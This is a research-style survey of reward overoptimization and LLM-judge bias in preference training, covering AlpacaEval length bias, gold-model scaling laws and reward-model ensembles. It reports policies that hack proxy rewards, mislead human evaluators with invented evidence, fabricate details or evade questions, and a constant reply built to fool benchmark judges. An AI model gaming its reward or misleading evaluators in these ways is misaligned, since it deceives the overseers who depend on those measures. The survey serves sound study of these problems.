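The AlpacaFarm team knew that people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and that its simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Optimizing for these preferences made answers longer. They averaged 278 characters from the starting model and 570 after best-of-16 sampling, and PPO's were longer still. In the announcement, Dubois and colleagues said they did not know how much of the improvement came from style and how much from accuracy.

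AlpacaFarm's human evaluation shows how much response length can matter. Raters gave the small PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval, compared with 44% for the PPO model.

A simulator should copy human biases, including the preference for longer answers, so the original evaluation did not correct for length. This bias became a problem once developers competed for places on a public leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the same model's ordinary answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

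Their correction fits a formula to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x)

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The θ terms represent the general quality of the model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for m. The tanh function levels off, so each increase in length counts for less than the one before. The last term lets the difficulty of each instruction, γ_x, affect the two models differently.

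After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if the quality and instruction terms cancel out and the length term is 0.6, the predicted win rate is 65% before the correction and 50% after it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the gap between the concise version, at 41.9%, and the detailed version, at 51.6%. The concise version still scored about eight points below the ordinary answers.

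The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, with modest evidence that the improvement was not due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places on the leaderboard, which is consistent with their developers having benefited from the length bias, knowingly or not.

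*How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024), by an engineer at Snorkel AI, describes one such case. The company used a ranking model to choose between its own model's answers, then trained the model on those choices with DPO. The ranking model and AlpacaEval's judge both gave higher scores to long answers, so the company's model learned to write them. Snorkel says it noticed the problem and asked for a length adjustment. This is the company's own account and puts it in a good light, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues also report the fall in the model's score from 34.9% to 30.0%.

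Comparing models at equal length may remove credit for useful information, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates a win rate into the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length, and qualities such as correctness, which do not. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, offers AlpacaEval without the length correction, so a win rate means little unless the researcher reports which version produced it.

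### A constant reply that beat the leaderboard

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether someone could deliberately manipulate the judge. The researchers submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction. A person would reject such a reply every time. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, but another reply that the researchers constructed won 76.9%, or 86.5% after the length correction. The correction raised its win rate because the reply was short. The best verified model on the leaderboard had a corrected win rate of 57.5%.

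Zheng and colleagues did not need access to the benchmark's instructions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented the attack. The same approach produced top scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which also use AI judges.

The experiment shows that a high correlation with human rankings holds only for the kinds of answers used to calculate it. Training a policy to score well with a similar judge could move it away from those kinds of answers without anyone intending to cheat. The experiment doesn't suggest that researchers cheated in ordinary papers on preference training. Their models answer the questions, and anyone who read a null model's output would notice the trick at once.

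### Do the methods still differ under equal tuning?

By 2024 researchers had proposed many alternatives to DPO. SimPO, for example, drops the starting model from DPO's formula and adjusts for answer length, while ORPO combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning in a single stage. *ConfPO* credits SimPO with "a significant improvement in performance." Such gains are hard to interpret if researchers tuned one method more carefully than another.

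Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight methods the same starting models and data, and tried at least six values of β (the constant in DPO's formula) and four learning rates for each. Many of the reported advantages disappeared. On the Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons. With a 3B model trained on UltraFeedback, the methods were statistically similar. Changing the training procedure raised ORPO's corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% in its original one-stage form to 24.1% when its preference training followed a separate fine-tuning stage. DPO scored 23.4% in that experiment.

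One difference remained after tuning. With an 8B model, the four methods that compare the two answers' scores did better than the four that raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's separately. On Arena-Hard, the first group scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the second between 13.5% and 17.3%. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the first group would take the top four places by chance 1 time in 70. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B. Research on these methods had therefore found a real difference, but it came from a broad design choice that many papers had not singled out.

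AlpacaEval 2 can show a much larger gap between two models than other benchmarks do. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO and SimPO by training the same model with each method on the same data, after trying a range of settings for SimPO. DPO scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO scored 28.4. Across the other ten benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, DPO's average lead was only 0.3 points. The AlpacaEval 2 gap may reflect a real difference in how the models write, but a reader who saw only that score would overestimate the gap in general ability.

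Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on school mathematics problems, which have definite answers. Li trained a 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but five runs were too few to confirm that difference under such a strict standard. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO at 1.5B, but at 7B it came first among the five methods tested, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. The study used one model family and gave the methods common settings instead of tuning each one. Li lists a β of 0.1, whereas the search in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried values from 2 to 10 for SimPO, so SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may be due more to the setting than to the method.

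*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared methods on three small models and found little difference between most of them. On SmolLM-3B, six methods averaged between 4.59 and 4.94 across eight kinds of task, and the model scored 4.84 before this training. ORPO was an exception on the other two models. On Llama-3.2-3B it scored 2.12, compared with 6.33 for the starting model, although a tuned version of ORPO had been among the best methods in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

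These results make it unlikely that small gains on AlpacaEval 2 reliably identified better training methods. It is harder to establish whether the benchmark also led researchers to propose so many methods. All 19 variants in Li's list date from 2024, the year after AlpacaFarm appeared, and an evaluation that costs under $10 makes a new variant easy to test. But DPO also appeared in 2023, and its short formula would have encouraged researchers to modify it whatever benchmark they used.

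## Gold reward models as substitutes for human judgment

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators with people. A year earlier, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had gone further in replacing people by defining one reward model's scores as the true preference. This made it practical to measure overoptimization in detail, and other groups have since repeated the design with their own gold models. Such experiments precisely measure departures from the gold model's scores, but how much they reveal about human preferences depends on how well that model represents people, especially when it scores the unusual answers that heavy optimization produces.

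### How the experiment works

As their gold model, Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its early instruction-following model InstructGPT. The experiment has five steps:

1. A policy that has already learned to follow instructions writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers set aside 10,000 for testing.
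3. A proxy reward model with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learns from the comparisons.
4. The researchers optimize the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers. These scores do not affect the optimization.

The researchers shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

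One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked highest as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Highest-ranked answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled in search of fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
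| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score for a single prompt moves erratically, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues described these curves with the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The average gold score R is:

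R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The logarithm is natural, and the researchers estimate the constants a and b separately for each method and proxy. A larger a means more real improvement early on, and a larger b means the harm from further optimization grows faster.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from the number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

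Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The gold score is then d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5 with a value of 1.25. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The score returns to zero at d = 5, erasing all the benefit of optimization, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers, the score would have fallen only from 1.25 to 1.16. Detecting such a small decline with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons.

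For reinforcement learning, the score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. The formula is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinitely steep rise. The researchers tried alternatives without this flaw, but they fitted or extrapolated worse.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the new gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from the early part of each curve to the rest, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose that formula.

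"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. This limits the practical use of its results, because a developer normally sees only the proxy score during training. To estimate the coefficients of the paper's gold-score formula for a new system, the developer would still need a trusted measure of true quality.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score that equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If both have bell-shaped distributions with a mean of zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score c is:

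c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The proxy score overstates the gain, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores never lowers the expected gold score.

The researchers therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation fits their finding that b is smaller for larger proxies, which may generalize better to unfamiliar answers.

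Collecting fresh labels during training should help for the same reason. Dividing reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and training a new proxy for each would, according to the formula, raise the final gold score by b d log k. The researchers derived this result by assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up, but they did not test it. They expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

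### What affected overoptimization

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n sampling, the coefficients a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every proxy size and let only b change.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not improve the gold score, but training once on four times as much data improved it substantially. The researchers were surprised that larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold. This result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and they wrote that it might be "an artifact of this particular setup."

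"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy's mistakes faster than the smaller one, though one might have expected it to.

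The experiments gave little support for the KL penalty commonly used in RLHF. At a given KL divergence, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

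KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Assumptions built into the method

The gold model always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred, even when the difference is tiny. Human raters often disagree about close pairs. Gao and colleagues tried choosing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier and they went back to fixed labels. Their proxies' errors therefore come from limited model size and data, not from inconsistent raters.

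In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimization until they added random errors to the labels, but Gao and colleagues saw it with perfectly consistent labels. One likely reason is that most of Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were much smaller than AlpacaFarm's 7B reward model and so made more mistakes for the policy to exploit. Gao and colleagues also drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, whereas AlpacaFarm's experiments stopped at 1,024. Neither study shows that overoptimization always requires noisy labels, or that noisy labels are unimportant when the raters are people.

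The gold model in this method is also larger than every proxy, and here all of the models used the GPT-3 architecture. Reward models that start from similar language models may make similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because all of them came from one language model. If a proxy and a gold model both overrate the same kind of answer, a policy can exploit that shared mistake and the experiment will record the result as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that correlation between reward models might prevent their results from applying in real settings.

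The most important assumption is that a learned model can serve as ground truth. The gold model learned from a limited set of human choices, so it can misjudge unfamiliar answers. On one riddle, it scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge". One riddle is weak evidence of the model's average accuracy, but it shows that a wrong answer can get a high gold score. Such mistakes matter more as optimization continues, because the answers become less like those that people judged.

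Gao and colleagues used one set of prompts for all their reported results, although they saw similar-looking curves in another OpenAI project. They doubted that their policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for systems that could. Coste and colleagues later built a version of the experiment with open models, which made the design easier for outsiders to reuse.

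### When the policy misleads its evaluators

Gao and colleagues acknowledged the method's main limitation, which is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They cited an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that copied those human judgments would have given the hand a high score.

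*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this second gap by separating three kinds of reward: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and the score used in training. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests. People had three minutes to judge each argument and ten minutes to judge each program.

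RLHF raised human approval of the story answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and of the programs by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers also rose, by 24.1 points on the stories with one reward model and by 18.3 points on the programs. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

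A gold model trained to predict these people's approval would have given the trained policies better scores. The experiment would then have appeared to show successful optimization, even though the models had mostly become more convincing. A larger gold model trained on the same mistaken approvals would not solve this problem, because it would reproduce the mistakes more accurately.

However, the size of the effect is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the released code, which they had planned to build on, and found that the policy usually received only the beginning of each story and the reward models received none of it. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer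 correctly, and the reward models could score only how plausible its argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed near chance, but the proxy reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not retrain a model on that task or repeat the human evaluation.

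Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. They replied that those judges had other help, and that the 2024 paper did not mention the restriction. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how much this experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF. The dispute does not affect the objection to gold models, which concerns what a gold score can detect, however often the problem occurs.

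Work on persuasion faces a similar difficulty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models optimized to persuade, but uses language models to simulate the people receiving the messages. It acknowledges that the simulated readers may respond differently from real people. A policy could learn to persuade simulated readers without becoming more persuasive to people, or the reverse.

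Asking people directly would not provide a perfectly stable standard either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. This suggests that people's explanations are weak evidence of why they chose an answer. The explanation page did not show the other answer, so the result partly reflects poor memory and doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary.

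Even this study used a gold model to examine the consequences. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels, used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were reversed, the proxy score kept rising as the number of answers grew, but the gold score did not improve. The gold model was "clean" only in the sense that Wu had not added errors to its training data, which still included the many doubtful labels already in HH-RLHF, so those labels also influenced the gold scores.

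### A larger gold model and a law for data

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the best achievable improvement in gold reward is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the improvement, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If data are scarce, moving the policy further from its starting point brings little benefit and risks overoptimization. Extra data eventually stop helping if the policy has to stay close to that point.

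The argument treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. A policy that moves by K nats can raise its expected reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Together, these limits give the law, and suitable data and policies can provably come within a constant factor of them.

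To test the effect of data, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy achieved. If the improvement were proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase would make the improvement only about 40% larger.

For the smallest proxy, with consistent labels and best-of-n sampling, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better in the tests with consistent labels. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

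Developers also cannot use the short version of the law to work out how much optimization a dataset will support. In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew at most 8,192 answers, which corresponds to a K of about 8. Log M passes 8 at about 3,000 comparisons, so read literally, the law implies that further data should have made no difference, but the gold reward kept rising. The full formula replaces log M with log(pM), where p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and nobody knows p for a real dataset.

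The study relaxes two of the earlier assumptions. Its gold model and proxies come from different families, and some experiments use noisy labels, 33.6% of which differ from the gold model's ranking. Most of these errors fall on close pairs, as human disagreements probably do. With this noise, the formula still explained about 95–96% of the variation. But the researchers trained no policies. They either picked the best of a fixed set of answers or gave higher weight to those with better proxy scores, and they left tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

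### Checking one model with another

Researchers can also check a gold model by comparing it with other evaluators. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) averaged two gold reward models, one based on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. The two models agreed on 91.4% of 444 pairs. Two judges from the unrelated Gemma 4 family agreed with the averaged gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. In a separate check, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with it on 87.0% of the pairs for which it made the same choice in both answer orders. Counting each inconsistent choice as half an agreement lowers that figure to about 79%.

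These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks. The two gold models are less independent than their different bases suggest, since both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The checks involved no people, so the agreement rates do not show how well any of the models represents human preferences. Models may agree with one another more than people do. The researchers who worked on OpenAI's summaries agreed on 73% of comparisons, although those pairs may have been harder to judge.

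During reinforcement learning in this study, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off, without the clear fall that Gao and colleagues had described. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy improvement had no matching improvement in gold reward. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a small decline. That explanation is compatible with the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since stopping early enough would also prevent a fall.

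Changing the proxy had a larger effect on behaviour. The researchers selected a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that were both 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained with the Qwen proxy invented details in 97–100% of answers about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Policies trained with the Llama proxy did so in 17–30%, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead. If the researchers had used only one of these proxies, they would have identified either fabrication or evasion as the main result of overoptimization, depending on the proxy.

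### Errors relative to an oracle

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) used a language model as a "synthetic oracle", whose answers the experiment treats as correct. They cite Gao and colleagues for this setup, which is direct evidence that the earlier design influenced theirs. They trained five preference models on the oracle's labels, then trained two policies to find pairs of answers on which the five disagreed.

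Disagreement was a useful but imperfect sign of error. The five models' average prediction matched the oracle on 92.0% of the pairs with the least disagreement and on 59.4% of those with the most. Among pairs that the policies produced, the share where disagreement exceeded a set level and the average prediction contradicted the oracle rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. Formenti and colleagues write that these errors "should not be read as departures from human judgment." Their method could help decide which pairs to show to people, but they did not test whether people would agree with the oracle on those pairs.

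The choice of gold model matters even more when researchers compare ways of building evaluators. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train policies, the policies trained with the immediate judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

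The gold model was a 32B version of Qwen3 trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes' ranking on 79% of held-out pairs. Like the more successful judges, it answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges similar to itself. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with an immediate judge began with the same line. Neither a gold model that compares two stories at a time nor a person who sees only one pair can detect repetition across the whole collection.

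Raychev and colleagues then had a different Qwen3 model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training in two of the settings. It chose those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 41.7% to 63.1%, so the result is consistent with a modest advantage, no advantage or a small disadvantage. The researchers therefore limit their main result to the gold model they used.

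## One open testbed for reward overoptimization and the studies built on it

Other researchers could not exactly repeat the experiment by Gao and colleagues because OpenAI had not released the models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it at two British universities from parts that anyone could download. They used it to test whether a policy would have more trouble exploiting an ensemble, which is a set of reward models whose scores are combined, than a single reward model. Later studies reused some of their data, models, methods and settings, and a few explained why, so this testbed's influence is unusually easy to trace.

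### Rebuilding the experiment from open parts

Coste and colleagues took the instructions and the gold model from AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues had trained the 7-billion-parameter gold model on human preferences. The other models came from Pythia, a suite released by Biderman and colleagues. Coste and colleagues used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters as the policy. To make the proxies, they took Pythia models of three sizes and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a score. The resulting proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

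After fine-tuning these models on 10,000 example answers, the researchers followed the original procedure with two additions. In one version of the experiment, they added noise by mislabelling 25% of the 46,000 pairs that the gold model had judged. They also trained five proxies on the same labels instead of one. The five differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The researchers combined the five scores and optimized the policy against the result, either by best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers or by PPO for 3,000 steps.

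Coste and colleagues added the noise because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons and, as they explain in an appendix, because overoptimization was hard to see without it. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU and reached a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, compared with about 10 for Gao and colleagues. As in AlpacaFarm, the noise was partly a way to make overoptimization appear with limited compute.

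With noisy labels, the open models reproduced the main pattern from OpenAI's experiment. Larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores, and optimizing further with PPO led to more overoptimization. A university group had confirmed a result previously shown only on one company's private models, and could now test a remedy.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models score answer a to prompt q, and R_i is the score from model i. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

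Mean: R(q, a) = (1/k) Σ R_i(q, a)

Worst-case optimization: R(q, a) = min R_i(q, a)

Uncertainty-weighted optimization: R(q, a) = mean of the R_i − λ × variance of the R_i

The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6. The mean is 2, the minimum is 1 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 0. If all five models give a second answer 1.5, it scores 1.5 under every rule. The first answer scores higher under the mean because of one model's mistake, but lower under the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score.

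In the best-of-n experiments with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score above the single-proxy average by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization did not lead to overoptimization, and mean optimization did so only when the labels were noisy.

The percentages make the improvement look larger than it was. A reward score has no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the scale starts. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single proxy's about 58% of the time, and the three rules were within a percentage point of each other. With the largest proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for uncertainty weighting.

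Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single proxy, the weight had to be 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. For their main PPO comparison, the researchers chose each method's penalty based on its final gold score. A developer who relies on human raters would have to pay for new judgments to compare settings this way.

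The experiments with single proxies suggest why an ensemble is useful. One of the five proxies did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but it had the worst loss on held-out comparisons. A developer using that loss to choose a reward model, as is usual, would not have chosen it.

Coste and colleagues also printed some sample answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained against a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The answers from the conservative methods were more readable, and Coste and colleagues considered them strong. But the ensemble methods' answers put Seattle–Tacoma airport anywhere from 10.7 to 70 miles away. One prompt is only an illustration, but a policy can evidently get a good gold score and still get simple facts wrong.

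### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied nearly the same question at Google at about the same time in *Helping or Herding?*, with different models and human preference data. They found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors) but do not eliminate it.

They built their reward models from T5, an older Google language model, which they pretrained from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task. These could be combined into two kinds of ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all start from the same pretrained model, as in the work by Coste and colleagues, while those of a pretraining ensemble each start from a different one.

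The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and writing summaries that agree with their source. For the first two, the reward models were trained on human comparisons released by Stiennon et al. and Bai et al., respectively. The 25 models for each task were about equally accurate on held-out data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

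Taking the minimum or median of several models' scores is a problem because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. One model could score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others without changing its predictions, and the minimum would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

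Pretraining ensembles did best. On the Reddit task, best-of-n sampling with the mean score of a pretraining ensemble of five 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. A larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell in many runs that used single models or fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, they fell only when the members were of the smallest size.

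The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models it was used to evaluate. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they instead evaluated with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on these data. One would expect this if the larger T5 model shared some of the smaller models' mistakes.

About 8% of the helpfulness answers in the human data were lists, but roughly half were after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Every member of the pretraining ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

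This study's greater pessimism more likely comes from the source of the labels than from different pretraining, since pretraining ensembles worked better than the kind Coste and colleagues had used. Random mislabelling favours no particular kind of answer, so the errors it causes may vary from one model to the next. Human choices contain consistent tendencies that every model can learn and a policy can then exaggerate.

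The two groups also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on a gold model trained on the choices of AlpacaFarm's raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. If the proxies and the gold model both overvalue length, longer answers count as an improvement. Neither study varied the labels and the measure separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the difference in results. The results are also more similar than the two titles suggest, because Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty to stop overoptimization under PPO.

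*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes mathematically how independent and shared errors differ. It treats the n members of an ensemble as independent draws from one training process, with r̄ as the average reward model that process would produce. As n grows, the policy optimized against the ensemble's mean score performs more like one optimized against r̄, and the expected gap in performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if r̄ equals the gold reward, but if r̄ is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

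By this account, quadrupling the number of ensemble members roughly halves the part of the problem due to independent errors and leaves the shared part unchanged. A fine-tuning ensemble keeps the quirks of its one pretrained model, while a pretraining ensemble averages over those quirks but keeps any bias in the preference data, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found. The theorem covers only the mean, not the two conservative rules, and assumes that training finds the best possible policy.

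### What later studies kept and replaced

Running several large reward models at once takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three small scoring layers on top of one shared model and used the lowest of the three scores. This gave gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models, using less time and memory.

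This design gives up most of the diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues had found valuable. Ahmed and colleagues knew that a similar design had been poor at flagging errors in earlier work on summarization, but suspected that their own results were better because AlpacaFarm's questions are more open-ended. They left tests on other datasets to future work, so their method may depend on the dataset they borrowed.

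Coste and colleagues collected all their preference labels before optimization, and they asked whether ensembles would still help if researchers periodically retrained the reward model on new labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied retraining more broadly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it.

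The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, although most methods improved little after the third. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original weights each round. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Averaging the proxies from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but with larger proxies, ensembles did nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

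More data may explain much of the benefit of pooling. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons, while proxies trained on only the latest labels had 1,000. If Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons also applies to these models, the first round fell below it, and some of the later improvement came from having enough labels.

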